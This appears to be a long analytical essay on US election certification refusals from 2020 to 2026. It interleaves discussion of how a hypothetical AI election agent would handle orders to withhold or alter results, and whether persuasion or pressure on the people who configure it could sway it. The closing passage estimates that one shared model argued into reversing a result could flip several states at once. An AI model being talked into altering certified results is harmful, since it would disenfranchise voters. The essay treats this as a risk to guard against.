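Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has a board of two Democrats and two Republicans, and the Republicans' refusal produced a tie. Detroit had small mismatches, as many large cities do, but Biden led in Michigan by about 154,000 votes. After the two Republicans changed their votes, Trump telephoned one of them, and two days later both said they wanted to rescind their votes to certify. The secretary of state's office replied that they had no legal way to do so. A lasting tie would not have blocked the result, because when a county board fails to certify, Michigan's state board must take over and finish within ten days. Voters later amended the state constitution to make the duty to certify explicit.

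Miller and Wilder think the offer of an audit may have made matters worse. Michigan already audits its elections, so the offer added no new check, and it may have strengthened the suspicion that something needed investigating. An election agent that offered extra checks to win over a reluctant board could make the same mistake.

New Mexico law gave the Otero board discretion only to summon poll workers to correct a specific error or omission in the returns. The board identified no such error or omission. The secretary of state petitioned the state supreme court on 14 June, the court ruled the next day, and the board certified on 17 June by two votes to one. Couy Griffin, the only member still opposed, said his vote rested on "my gut feeling and my own intuition".

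Cochise County came closer to doing damage. If its board had not certified before the state canvass, officials would have had to complete the statewide totals without the county's 47,000 votes. The county leans Republican, so its two Republican supervisors could have given a congressional seat to the Democrats. One of them later conceded that the refusal was a protest against the election in neighbouring Maricopa County and that the complaint about machines was "the only thing we have to stand on". The judge did not need to consider this motive, because Arizona's statute gave the supervisors no power to refuse on either ground.

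The criminal cases moved much more slowly. A grand jury indicted both supervisors, Peggy Judd and Tom Crosby, in November 2023. Judd pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failing to perform an election officer's duty, a misdemeanour, in a deal that called for at least 90 days of unsupervised probation and a fine of up to $500, according to Votebeat's *Cochise County supervisor accepts plea agreement for refusing to certify midterm election* (2024). She said she had always trusted the county's elections and had delayed to get more information for worried residents. She had also told Votebeat that she was bitter that some of the people who had pressured her did not help with her legal defence.

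Crosby argued that legislative immunity protected him. That immunity covers votes on policy, so his defence depended on treating certification as a choice. An Arizona appeals court rejected it (Sievers, in *Appeals court*). In September 2026, nearly four years after the refusal, Crosby was still under indictment and the state was opposing his latest attempt to have the case dismissed (Riley (2026), in *State argues against indicted Cochise County supervisor's motion*). By contrast, the court order had produced a certificate within ninety minutes.

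On 9 July 2024, Washoe County commissioners voted 3–2 against certifying recounts of two primary races, though neither recount had changed the winner. Nevada's secretary of state asked the state supreme court the next day for a writ of mandamus to compel certification, and on 16 July the commission certified 4–1. One commissioner who switched said he was acting under threat of prosecution. The court then dismissed the case as moot, without issuing the statewide ruling that officials had wanted before the presidential election.

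Muller points out in *Election Subversion and the Writ of Mandamus* that mandamus depends on reliable state courts and may encourage grandstanding, since a board member can gain publicity by refusing to certify and leave a judge to prevent any harm. He suggests reducing officials' discretion further, letting another official certify instead, and ensuring that cases can start in the state supreme court, as Otero's did.

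### When a board certifies but leaves votes out

A harder case arose after Pennsylvania's May 2022 primary, when Berks, Fayette and Lancaster counties certified results that excluded mail ballots received on time in envelopes without a handwritten date. Under state law, voters were supposed to write the date. But a federal appeals court had just held that rejecting ballots for this omission violated the Civil Rights Act, and a state court had ordered counties to count them for the time being.

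The state sued on 11 July and won on 19 August, and the counties complied by 25 August, about two months after they announced the exclusion. The judge would not grant mandamus because the earlier state order was only preliminary, and so had to decide the underlying question of law first. That question has remained difficult. A week before the November 2022 election, Pennsylvania's supreme court barred counties from counting such ballots. A year later, a federal judge ordered counties to count them, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold.

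The state court had anticipated a reversal. It told counties to send two totals, one with the undated ballots and one without.

A fourth county, Butler, also left these ballots out and told the state in a letter. State staff mistakenly recorded the county as having none. By the time they noticed, the state had certified the races that included Butler, and it took no further action. A missing category of ballots can go unnoticed even after the county has disclosed it, whereas a refusal to sign leads to television coverage and a lawsuit within days. An agent that reports an exclusion to the state should therefore ask for an acknowledgement and keep asking until it gets one.

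### The 2026 midterms

*Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reported that Republican representatives in six Colorado counties declined to sign the results of the November 2026 election. The counties were Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson. The refusals had no effect. Colorado requires only a majority of a county's canvass board to certify, and the secretary of state had certified the statewide results on 27 November. In El Paso County, the board consists of the county clerk and one representative from each major party, so one member's refusal cannot produce the kind of tie that stopped certification in Wayne County.

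Jefferson County's Republican chair gave an unanswered question as his reason for refusing to certify, but did not specify the question. Arapahoe County's representative gave no public reason. After refusing to sign the primary results earlier in the year, he had said, "I don't need to give you an answer." Several Colorado board members had also refused in 2023 and 2024, according to *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026).

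Elsewhere, opponents of certification made even less progress. Arizona's secretary of state certified the results and pointed to the absence of large protests (Beck (2026), *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says*). *Despite smooth midterms, Valley election leaders still can't get along* (Buchanan (2026)) reported that Maricopa County's recorder, Justin Heap, skipped the meeting at which the county canvassed its votes. His attendance was not needed, because county supervisors certify the results in Arizona. The Colorado refusals appear to be the only ones reported by news outlets by early December, though a split vote in a small county could easily escape notice.

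In Texas, the Potter County Republican Party sued before the election to stop the state from certifying the results unless officials counted every paper ballot by hand. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on 24 November because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury. He called their claims about hacking "speculation layered on speculation" (Rivas, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*).

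### What a signature attests

David Brown, the Republican representative in Boulder County, made the best case for refusing to certify. He objected that the board had to certify a result that depended on the chain of custody, signature checks, network monitoring and software security, but could not examine any of them. "Certification implies confidence," he wrote. "Confidence implies verification." He did not claim to have evidence of wrongdoing. The county party also criticized the choice of contests for the post-election audit, saying it had covered only races with wide margins.

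Brown has a point about the signature. If a member must sign regardless, voters cannot tell from the signature whether that member trusts the election. It also seems odd to appoint a representative of each party and then leave them nothing to approve. Brown also cannot easily take his doubts to a judge, as the Potter County case shows. Courts are much more willing to hear candidates with a specific complaint than citizens with a general one.

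The usual reply is that he has misread the word "certify." Protect Democracy's *The dangerous misconception that could muck up the 2024 election* (2024) describes certification as the formal end of the canvass, not an endorsement of the election. A court clerk who certifies a copy of a judgment confirms that the copy is accurate without vouching for the judge. A canvasser likewise confirms that the totals match the returns. Other people check the machines and the signatures, and party representatives can watch for errors in the canvass itself. Jefferson County's clerk, Amanda Gonzalez, said neither party there had raised concerns about the legitimacy of the outcomes.

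The reply is correct about the law, but a certificate that needs this much explanation is badly worded. States could print on it exactly what the signers have checked, and let them attach a statement of what they could not check. An election agent could draft such a certificate in every county, stating, for example, that it had included every precinct on the official list, compared ballots with check-ins and added the totals, but had not examined signatures or software. Board members could then sign without claiming confidence they did not have. Some would still refuse, but they would have to explain which statement was false.

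### North Carolina's Ninth District

Mark Harris, a Republican, led Dan McCready by 905 votes in the November 2018 race for a North Carolina seat in Congress. The State Board of Elections refused to certify the result. Investigators found that McCrae Dowless, an operative working for Harris's campaign, had paid people to collect absentee ballots in Bladen County, which state law forbids. Some of his workers forged witness signatures, and some filled in choices that voters had left blank.

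A rule that election officials must always certify would have put Harris in Congress. In January 2019, he petitioned a court to order certification. Judge Paul Ridgeway refused because the investigation was the State Board's responsibility. After a public hearing in February, at which Harris called for a new election, the board voted 5–0 to hold one. Dan Bishop, another Republican, won it in September.

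The State Board had powers that the boards in Otero and Cochise lacked. North Carolina law lets it investigate fraud, compel witnesses to testify, take up a complaint on its own initiative and order a new election. At least four of its five members must agree to a new election, and no party may hold more than three seats, so one party cannot order one alone. County boards in North Carolina also have some power to hear formal protests, which is why Griffin filed his with them in 2024. In each case, a statute grants the authority and sets out a procedure, with notice and evidence, and the losing side can appeal.

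The procedure was slow, leaving the district without a representative for more than eight months. In a state without such a board, the fraud would have gone to an election contest, and the apparent winner might have held the office in the meantime. Legislatures accept this drawback of the ministerial rule because a county board with the power to stop a fraud could also use that power to commit one.

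The fraud would have been hard for an election agent to detect from the canvass alone. Forged witness signatures do not change the number of ballots, so the Bladen returns could have reconciled perfectly. One warning sign in the data was that Harris won 61 percent of the county's mail votes, although registered Republicans had cast only 19 percent of them. An agent that compared the problem with the margin might still have dismissed it, because Harris received only about 420 mail votes in Bladen and would have stayed ahead without them. That comparison works for three stray ballots, but not for a fraud of unknown size that may also have involved ballots nobody returned. North Carolina law permits a new election when irregularities taint the whole result, even if nobody can prove that they changed the winner.

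An agent in Bladen County should have sent the odd pattern to the State Board, preserved the envelope records and prepared the county's return on time. It should not have withheld the return or guessed which votes to remove. An agent working for the State Board should have stopped preparing Harris's certificate once the board voted to investigate. When anyone tells an agent to hold a certificate, it should ask which law allows the board to withhold it and whether the board has begun the procedure the law requires. In 2018 the State Board could have named the law and shown that it had begun the procedure, but the Cochise supervisors could not have named any such law.

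## Georgia's 2024 certification rules and state election laws since 2020

Georgia officials had a better argument for refusing to certify in 2024 than the Cochise County supervisors, who could not name a law that let them refuse. Their argument was better because the state agency that makes election rules adopted new ones in the three months before the presidential election. Unlike a lawyer's memo, these rules were binding on counties unless a court struck them down, because the agency had legal power to make rules.

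### The rules and the arguments over them

The Georgia State Election Board has five members. At a rally on 3 August 2024, Trump praised three of them as "pitbulls", as Atlanta Civic Circle (2024) reported. The state Republican Party had appointed Janice Johnston, and the Republican-controlled state Senate and House had appointed Rick Jeffares and Janelle King. Over the next seven weeks these three outvoted the Democratic Party's appointee, Sara Tindall Ghazal, and the chair, John Fervier, whom the Republican governor had appointed. They passed three rules that affected certification, each by 3–2:

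- On 6 August, the board redefined certifying as attesting "after reasonable inquiry" that the results were complete and accurate. The Georgia State Election Board's *Minutes State Election Board Meeting* (2024) record the vote. The rule did not define a reasonable inquiry.
- On 19 August, according to the Georgia State Election Board's minutes for that day, it amended the rule under which county board members would be able to examine all election-related documents before certifying.
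- On 20 September, it required poll workers to count ballots by hand after the polls closed. The Atlanta Voice's *Georgia State Election Board approves new rules* explains that three workers would sort the ballots into stacks of 50 and count until they agreed on a total. If it differed from the machines' figures, the poll manager would look for the reason. The workers would count only the ballots, not the votes for each candidate.

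Michael Heekin, a Republican member of Fulton County's election board, proposed the first rule. He told reporters that "reasonable" has an established legal meaning, according to ABC News' *Georgia election board says counties can do more to investigate election results*. Johnston argued that the rule would change little in most elections and that an inquiry was less demanding than an audit (Washington Examiner's *Georgia election board approves rule requiring ‘reasonable inquiry’ before certifying results*). The Federalist's *Georgia Elections Board Confirms Officials’ Right To ‘Reasonable Inquiry’ Before Certifying Elections* (2024) noted that the wording came from an Election Assistance Commission definition. However, the Commission only advises election offices, and its definition does not override a state's deadline.

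Supporters also had a sympathetic example in Julie Adams, Heekin's Republican colleague in Fulton County. Her oath of office required her to prevent "fraud, deceit, or abuse", and she thought she could not keep that oath if she had to sign results she had been unable to check.

The day before the board's September vote, the attorney general's office warned that several proposed rules "very likely exceed the Board's statutory authority", according to a memo quoted in a *Petition* (2024) against the rules. The office added that courts disfavour rule changes so close to an election. The secretary of state's office and a group of county election officials also advised against the hand count. A second *Petition* (2024) called the hand count a "poison pill" that could use up much of the week counties have to certify.

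Fervier, the Republican-appointed chair, also had legal doubts. Muscogee Board's *Complaint* (2024), a lawsuit by one county's election board, quotes his warning that members who voted for the rules would be acting against their own lawyers' advice. In a later motion, the Muscogee Board told the court that it could not obey the hand-count rule without breaking state law. James Hall, a member of Chatham County's election board, said under oath that he did not know whether to follow the statute or the rules and feared legal consequences if he chose wrongly. An AI election agent in his county would have had the same problem.

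### What the courts decided

Adams had voted against certifying the presidential primary in March 2024 and abstained after the May primary. She then asked a court to declare that certification was discretionary. Judge Robert McBurney ruled in *Final Order* on 14 October that no board member may refuse to certify or abstain "under any circumstance". He accepted that officials have discretion over smaller tasks, such as how to investigate a precinct with more votes than voters. But they must finish by the deadline, and those who do not perform their duties risk suspension or a misdemeanour charge.

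Adams's lawyers relied on a clause that tells officials who discover error or fraud to "compute and certify the votes justly". They read "justly" as permission to leave out precincts that a board considered tainted. The majority in the invented county wants to do nearly the same thing. McBurney rejected the lawyers' reading because nothing in the statute lets a board declare fraud or decide its consequences. The board must count the votes and report its suspicions to the district attorney. A board member can also bring an election contest, like any other voter, and the other side can answer the claims in open court.

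McBurney recalled a case in which Georgia's legislature treated certification as a choice. Eugene Talmadge won the 1946 election for governor but died before taking office. The legislature, which certified the result, decided that a dead man was not a "person" who could have won a majority, and chose his son Herman instead. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed the legislature's decision in 1947, reasoning that the same power would let canvassers deny office to a living winner.

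On 15 October McBurney temporarily blocked the hand count in a suit by Cobb County's election board (League of Women Voters' *Case Summary*). The next day Judge Thomas Cox declared seven of the board's rules "illegal, unconstitutional and void" (Brumback 2024) and ordered the board to tell election officials immediately. The Republican National Committee and the state party appealed, but on 22 October the Georgia Supreme Court declined to speed up the appeal or suspend Cox's order, so none of the seven rules applied in November. Adams voted to approve the general election results (AJC, *Georgia appeals court rules election boards must certify results*, 2025).

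The Georgia Supreme Court issued its final decision in *Republican National Committee et al. v. Eternal Vigilance Action, Inc. et al* on 10 June 2025. Chief Justice Peterson (2025) wrote for the court that the state constitution gives the legislature the power to make election law. The board may fill in details of a statute but may not "go beyond, change, or contradict" it. The court applied that test to each rule the voters in the case had standing to challenge.

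| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inquiry | Struck down | The statute lists the steps before certification and requires officials to certify even if they find error or fraud |
| Access to all documents | Struck down | The statute allows a full review only in a precinct with more votes than voters or ballots |
| Hand count of ballots | Struck down | Workers could have waited until the next day, but the statute tells them to start processing ballots as soon as the polls close |
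| Photo ID for people returning someone else's ballot | Struck down | The statute has no such requirement |
| Video cameras on drop boxes after hours | Upheld | The statute already requires constant surveillance, and the rule only settles how to do it |

The court sent two other rules, on poll watchers and daily turnout reports, back to the trial court to reconsider whether Hall could challenge them as a county official. The court also reversed Cox's finding that the rules violated the US Constitution.

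The board's lawyers had a respectable argument based on a 1990 decision, in which the same court had let a state commission approve the compulsory taking of public property whenever it found the taking "reasonable, necessary, and in the public interest". If a standard that loose was enough, the legislature's instruction to make rules for "fair, legal, and orderly" elections should have been enough too. Peterson conceded that the 1990 decision would have led the court to uphold all the challenged rules, and the court overruled that decision.

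Three weeks later, Judge Pipkin (2025), in *Adams v. Fulton County et al*, upheld McBurney's ruling on the duty to certify. His court told McBurney to reconsider the part that gave Adams broader access to documents, because the Supreme Court had since read the statute more narrowly.

### What three kinds of agent would have done

The table shows a hypothetical Georgia county that used an election agent throughout this period. The agent with fixed rules starts preparing for each new rule when the board adopts it, applies the rule once it takes effect, and removes it when a court order reaches the county. The deadline to certify the general election was 12 November, so until then the agents would only have been preparing.

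| Date | Event | Agent with fixed rules | Agent that judges legality | Agent that follows officials and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2024 | Inquiry rule adopted | Adds an inquiry step, but needs a programmer to define when the inquiry ends | Plans to certify on time whatever the inquiry finds | Plans an inquiry and asks the county's lawyer about the deadline |
| 19 August | Document rule adopted | Prepares to open every file to any member who asks | Plans to open all files only for precincts with excess votes | Prepares to open every file |
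| 20 September | Hand-count rule adopted | Schedules the count | Advises against the count, citing the attorney general's memo | Schedules the count and sends the memo to the county's lawyer |
| 14 October | McBurney rules that certification is mandatory | Keeps the inquiry step, with a fixed end before the deadline | Keeps its plan | Plans to certify by the deadline |
| 15 October | McBurney blocks the hand count | Removes the count | Keeps its plan | Cancels the count |
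| 16 October | Cox voids seven rules | Removes all seven | Obeys, even if it thinks the camera rule is valid | Stops following all seven |
| 22 October | Supreme Court declines to act quickly | No change | No change | No change |
| 12 November | Deadline | Prepares the certificate | Prepares the certificate | Prepares the certificate |
| 10 June 2025 | Supreme Court upholds one rule and strikes down four | Restores the camera rule | Restores the camera rule | Restores the camera rule |

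All three agents would have been ready to certify on 12 November, mainly because counties and voters sued early and the judges ruled before the election. If the board had adopted the inquiry rule on 4 November, the agents might have acted differently at the deadline. The fixed-rule agent's decision would have depended on how its programmer defined a finished inquiry. If the code required every board member to be satisfied, one member could have blocked certification.

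Freezing the rules would have helped only if it was done on certain dates. A version frozen on 1 August would have left out all three certification rules. A version frozen on 1 October would have left out the hand-count rule, which had not yet taken effect, but it would have included the inquiry and document rules, and the county would have needed its keyholders to remove them after Cox's order.

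The agent that judges legality would have had difficulty with the document and hand-count rules. The 1990 precedent supported upholding them, but the statute's wording and the attorney general's memo weighed against them. A careful agent might also have found a 2020 footnote in which some of the justices doubted the 1990 decision. A forecast of 60 percent for either outcome would have been sensible. If the agent had refused to schedule the hand count and the rule had remained in force, the county would have had to find and train workers in the last weeks before the election.

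But the agent did not need to predict whether the inquiry rule was valid, because a county could follow the rule and still certify by the statutory deadline, 5 p.m. on a fixed day, if it ended its inquiry in time. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger took this position two days after the vote, when he wrote that he fully expected counties to meet the deadline (Axios' *New Georgia election rule requires county to probe election results* (2024)).

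An agent that followed the officials would have done well here if it ranked the statute above the board's rules. It could have scheduled a hand count that might later prove unnecessary, since cancelling one wastes some staff time but loses no votes. Missing the deadline is harder to undo. An agent can therefore follow a doubtful rule while doing so takes little effort and is reversible, and stop where the rule would require it to break a clear statute.

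If the invented county were in Georgia and its majority cited the inquiry rule, all three agents should still include every precinct. The rule let a board ask questions before certifying, but not remove votes if the answers didn't satisfy it.

### The Georgia board since the ruling

The State Election Board has passed few rules since June 2025, according to Groves's *Georgia’s election board faces a reckoning after Democratic sweep* (2026). In July 2026 it required counties to combine their precinct results in public and gave its own members access to the secretary of state's operations centre on election night (AM 1180 Radio's *Georgia State Election Board Approves New Rules Aimed at Increasing Election Transparency* (2026)). Critics questioned whether the board had the authority to give its members this access.

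It has also become harder to tell who acts for the board. Groves reports that the board's executive director, James Mills, repeatedly acted without most members' knowledge or approval. Before the midterms he asked the US Justice Department to investigate the state's voting system, a request that frustrated most of the board. An AI agent that treated a letter from Mills as an instruction from the board could have been wrong.

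Democrats won the governorship and a narrow majority in the state House in November 2026, so they can expect to appoint at least one new board member. Draft bylaws circulated after the election would protect Mills and the staff from dismissal for a year after any change in the board's membership and let its investigators question county employees under oath. Tindall Ghazal called the bylaws "legislation masquerading under another name", and the board did not act on them at its next meeting. The governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to replace the board with a more independent body.

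### State laws since 2020

Critics often trace the Georgia board's conduct to SB 202, the state's March 2021 election law. The law removed the secretary of state as the board's chair and let the legislature choose the chair, though the governor can fill a vacancy when the legislature is not in session. It also let the board suspend county election officials and install temporary replacements, and it cut the time counties have to certify results from ten days to six. The legislators who wrote it cited a loss of confidence in elections after claims of voter suppression in 2018 and of fraud in 2020. Opponents feared that a partisan state board would take over election administration in Democratic counties.

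Neither side's account fits the later events well. The board reviewed Fulton County's elections and decided in 2023 not to take them over. The new chair voted against all three certification rules in 2024, and the members who passed them held seats that existed before SB 202. If Raffensperger had remained chair, the vote would probably still have been 3–2. However, the board's power to suspend officials gave counties a reason to fear disobeying it, even when they thought its rules were unlawful.

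Other legislatures have also changed who runs elections. In 2023 Texas abolished the post of elections administrator in Harris County, which includes Houston, and returned the work to two elected officials. The sponsors cited ballot paper shortages at polling places in 2022. The county's leaders objected that the law applied only to the state's largest Democratic county. North Carolina similarly transferred control of its State Board of Elections to the Republican state auditor.

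Michigan limited officials' discretion over certification. In November 2022, 60 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that makes certification a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of each canvasser. County boards must rely solely on the returns from precincts and absentee counting boards, including any corrections. Supporters wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2020 dispute in Wayne County. The amendment also covered early voting and voter identification, and opponents complained that it put too many details in the constitution, where the legislature could not change them on its own. In 2024 the legislature also left fraud investigations to prosecutors instead of canvassers. Republican critics thought this removed a useful check.

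The amendment has not stopped refusals entirely. In May 2024 Delta County's board deadlocked over a recall election, then certified it a few days later after state officials warned its members about their duty.

Most counts of election laws measure access to voting rather than changes to certification. The Brennan Center, which opposes many new voting restrictions, classes a law as restrictive if any provision makes it harder for eligible people to register, stay registered or vote, and as expansive if any provision makes these things easier. One law can be both. Georgia's SB 202, for example, limited drop boxes but required a second Saturday of early voting. By the center's count in December 2021, 19 states had passed 34 restrictive laws that year and 25 states had passed 62 expansive ones.

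States have continued both to tighten voting rules and to expand voter protections. In 2025, Kansas ended a three-day grace period for mail ballots that arrive after election day. Supporters wanted one clear deadline, and critics said voters would lose their votes because of slow mail. That same year, Colorado passed a voting rights act that lets voters challenge discriminatory local election practices in state court. Neither law changed who certifies a result or when a board may refuse to certify it.

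Michigan's amendment is unusually easy for an election agent to apply because it lists the documents a county board may rely on. If the invented county were in Michigan, the agent could check the board's order against that list, which includes the returns from the dropped precincts but not the lawyer's memo.

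## Why officials refused to change the 2020 results, and whether automation would protect such refusals

Michigan's 2022 amendment tells county canvassers to rely only on the returns. Aaron Van Langevelde had described a canvasser's job similarly two years earlier, under far more pressure. He was one of two Republicans on Michigan's four-member Board of State Canvassers, which met on 23 November 2020 to certify Biden's win. Trump and his lawyers also sought help from other Republicans, who all refused: the leaders of Michigan's legislature, the speaker of Arizona's House and Georgia's secretary of state. A developer could build only some of these officials' reasons into an AI election agent.

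### Four refusals

Van Langevelde's own party pressured him. Election Law Blog quotes Tim Alberta's Politico report that the state and national party chairs and Trump all wanted the board to delay, although all 83 counties had already certified. Bridge Michigan's *Canvassers certify election. Joe Biden wins Michigan, its 16 electoral votes* quotes an activist who urged people to tell the board's two Republicans that they would never vote Republican again unless the board blocked the result.

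The board could adjourn for a necessary purpose, and some people wanted it to adjourn for an audit of the vote. But only the secretary of state and county clerks could audit the election, and only after certification. "We can't create the necessity out of thin air," Van Langevelde said (The State News, 2020). He voted to certify, saying, "We have a duty to certify this election based on these returns" (PBS, *Watch live*).

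Three days before that meeting, Trump had brought Mike Shirkey and Lee Chatfield, the leaders of Michigan's Senate and House, to the White House. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan GOP leader* (2022), he wanted legislators to refuse to certify the results, although certification in Michigan is the canvassers' job. In recorded testimony included in the House January 6th Committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022), Shirkey was unsure of his exact words to Trump but thought he had probably said, "We are going to follow the law." Trump later posted Shirkey's phone number online, and Shirkey received nearly 4,000 text messages.

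Rusty Bowers, the speaker of Arizona's House, had campaigned with Trump. He testified that Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani called him after the election to ask for an official committee hearing on fraud. They also wanted the legislature to replace Biden's electors under a legal theory Bowers had never heard of. When Bowers asked whether anyone had done this before, Giuliani said he did not think so. Bowers also asked for the names of the dead people and illegal immigrants who had supposedly voted. Trump told Giuliani to provide them, but Bowers never received them. By Bowers's account, Giuliani said at a later meeting, "We've got lots of theories; we just don't have the evidence."

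On 4 January 2021 Eastman asked Bowers to hold a vote on decertifying the electors. Bowers replied that he could not even call the legislature into session without a two-thirds vote, and his party had only a bare majority. He recalled Eastman telling him to "just do it and let the courts sort it out". Trump disputes part of Bowers's account. On the day of the hearing, Trump issued a statement claiming that Bowers had told him the election was rigged. Bowers denied this under oath.

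Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, received the most explicit request. Trump had lost Georgia by 11,779 votes. In a phone call on 2 January 2021, transcribed in CNN's *Read the full transcript and listen to Trump’s audio call*, he told Raffensperger, "I just want to find 11,780 votes," and suggested that there was nothing wrong with saying the state had "recalculated". He also said that failing to report fraud was a criminal offence and "a big risk" to Raffensperger and his lawyer, Ryan Germany.

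Some of what Trump's side wanted was reasonable. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer on the call, complained that the state kept announcing the findings of its investigations without sharing the records, and that their lawsuit still had no judge. Another lawyer, Kurt Hilbert, said he would accept that his figure of 24,149 illegal votes was wrong if the state could show him why. Germany offered to arrange a meeting to show him, but would not hand over legally protected data. Raffensperger told Trump that each side had its own information and that a court would have to decide.

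By then, officials had counted Georgia's 5 million ballots three times, once by hand. Raffensperger's office had also checked the fraud claims one by one. Trump's side alleged in lawsuits that 10,315 dead people had voted, and the office eventually found four. Trump's side also alleged 66,000 underage voters and 2,423 unregistered voters, and the office found none. Of 2,056 supposed felons, at most 74 were still serving a sentence.

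### The reasons they gave

| Official | No legal power | No evidence | Oath or conscience | Fear of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Langevelde | The board could act only on the returns | Called the fraud claims unproven | Said afterwards that his conscience was clear | Canvassers who refused to certify risked lawsuits or charges |
| Shirkey and Chatfield | Would follow the law | Shirkey thought the people texting him believed untrue things | – | Mass messages pushed Shirkey towards giving in |
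| Bowers | No law let him replace the electors | Giuliani never supplied the names | Cited his oath and his religious faith | Harassment pushed him towards giving in |
| Raffensperger | Courts decide disputed claims | His office had checked each claim | Cited his oath | Trump hinted that refusing was a crime |

Fear explains very little of why officials refused, because nearly all the threats pushed them to do what Trump wanted. Michigan was a partial exception, since John Pirich, who taught law at Michigan State University, warned that state canvassers who refused to certify could face personal lawsuits and even criminal charges, according to Michigan Public (2020). His warning may have influenced Van Langevelde, but Van Langevelde's public explanations concern the board's powers. In a 2021 speech quoted in States United's *The January 6 Hearings*, he said political leaders had urged the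 board to withhold certification "even though we had no legal authority to do so".

People who explain their own good conduct to a sympathetic committee may give their most admirable motives. Raffensperger cited his oath at the hearing, but on the call he had argued only about the figures and the courts. Bowers's explanation has better support, because he read the committee a passage from his December 2020 journal in which he had written that he would not "play with laws I swore allegiance to".

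Lack of legal power is the easiest of these reasons to build into an agent. Bowers told the committee that he could not act unless the law specifically authorised him to. A developer could give an election agent the same default by listing the steps state law allows and having the agent refuse anything else until somebody identified a statute or court order that permitted it. The list would not settle every case, because the Michigan board did have the power to adjourn, and Van Langevelde had to recognise that nobody had given a proper reason to use it.

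An agent could also check some kinds of evidence, such as by comparing a list of voters with death records, which software does well. But Georgia's investigators also reviewed about 48 hours of video and interviewed the people who had been present, which an agent in a county office could not do alone. An agent that refused only for lack of evidence might comply if it were given forged evidence. Even if Giuliani had produced a convincing list of names, Bowers would have had no power to replace the electors. An agent should therefore first check who has the authority to make the change, and send any evidence of fraud to investigators or a court.

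Conscience is harder to specify, although Anthropic tries to train something like it into Claude. Sincere people can draw opposite conclusions from similar oaths. Bowers thought his oath forbade him to overturn a certified result, while Julie Adams in Fulton County thought hers forbade her to certify one she could not check. An AI agent has no fear, so it would not be moved by a threat of prosecution like the one that helped move a Washoe County commissioner to certify in 2024.

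### Threats and departures

Some of the worst harassment fell on workers who had no power over the result. Giuliani publicised a video of Shaye Moss and her mother, Ruby Freeman, counting ballots in Fulton County, and falsely accused them of fraud, saying they had passed USB drives to each other. Moss testified that her mother had handed her a ginger mint. Strangers tried to force their way into Moss's grandmother's house to make a "citizen's arrest", and Freeman left her own home for about two months on the FBI's advice.

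Such experiences are common, though usually milder. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32 percent of local officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38 percent in 2025. The researchers emailed 8,760 officials, received 834 replies, and weighted them by region and size of jurisdiction. The margin of error was 3 points in each year, so the fall is probably larger than chance alone would produce. But fewer than one in ten replied, and officials with bad experiences may have been more or less likely to do so. The survey also missed anyone who had already quit.

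The 32 percent covers a wide range of conduct, because the survey counts demeaning comments as abuse. Fourteen percent reported threats, and 65 percent of those respondents had received one in person, according to the Brennan Center's summary. Half of all respondents worried about political leaders interfering with their work, and 45 percent about politically motivated investigations. More than half thought threats and harassment would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers.

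Some of the people involved in the 2020 count have left their posts. Moss testified in June 2022 that no permanent worker or supervisor shown in the Fulton County video still worked there, herself included. In Michigan, the Republican Party refused to nominate Van Langevelde for another term. AlterNet, a partisan outlet citing the Detroit Free Press, reported in *Michigan Republican Party seeks to replace GOP board member* (2021) that he said he was not surprised.

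A Detroit News investigation found that Republicans had replaced the canvassers who voted to certify Biden's win in eight of Michigan's 11 largest counties, as reported in HPPR's *They played a crucial role in confirming Biden's 2020 win* (2022). The new Republican canvasser in Wayne County, Robert Boyd, said he would not have approved the 2020 results (PolitiFact's *New GOP canvassers who embrace election lies*). The count covers one party's choices in one state and does not measure how many election workers across the country quit because of threats, or how often Michigan Republicans replaced canvassers before 2020.

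### The case for an agent

An AI agent has no home, family or career that anyone can threaten, and no party can punish it by denying it another term. If a caller demanded 11,780 votes, it could give the same answer however many times they called. It could also retain knowledge that would otherwise be lost when experienced staff leave.

That knowledge mattered in Georgia, where Trump insisted that workers in the video had scanned each ballot three times. Gabriel Sterling, a senior official in Raffensperger's office, explained that when a high-speed scanner misreads a batch, staff delete the batch and scan it again. An agent that had logged each deleted batch and its rescan could have produced the record the same day, even if everyone on that shift had since resigned. But it could not have preserved habits that nobody had written down and that it had never observed.

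A good record might not have stopped the threats. Sterling described reviewing the claims with a lawyer he knew, who accepted each correction and then said, "I just know in my heart they cheated."

### Where the pressure would go

If an AI agent did more of the work, pressuring officials at home or by phone would probably be less effective, but the people who configure the agent, pay for it or can switch it off could still be pressured. Technical staff are already targets. In December 2020, a young contractor for Dominion, the company that supplied Georgia's voting machines, received death threats and a picture of a noose after he transferred a report to a county computer so that he could read it.

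Ten days before he called Raffensperger, Trump also telephoned a lower-ranking official, Frances Watson, the investigator supervising a signature audit. He told her that people would praise her when "the right answer comes out". In an office with an AI election agent, a similar call might go to the employee who writes the agent's instructions. That employee would probably be less well known than Raffensperger and have less legal protection. A refusal to change the instructions would also attract less notice than a secretary of state's refusal to change the count.

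An agent would also be easier to replace than a canvasser. Michigan Republicans had to wait for Van Langevelde's term to end, and by then he had voted to certify the results. A board that disliked its agent's answer could change the settings or switch to another company's model the same day. A county could prevent some of this by requiring several keyholders to approve changes, as it could with fixed rules. Officials would still need a way to shut the agent off if it malfunctioned. Shutting it off should hand the work to staff who have their own copy of the returns, so that the count can continue.

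### One model in many offices

Trump needed 38 more electoral votes in 2020, and no two of the six states his campaign was contesting had that many combined. To win by reversing state results, he needed officials in at least three states to give in. If each of three states had a 10 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all three would give in would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If all three offices instead relied on the same model, and a given argument had a 10 percent chance of getting it to reverse a result, the chance of reversing all three would be 10 percent.

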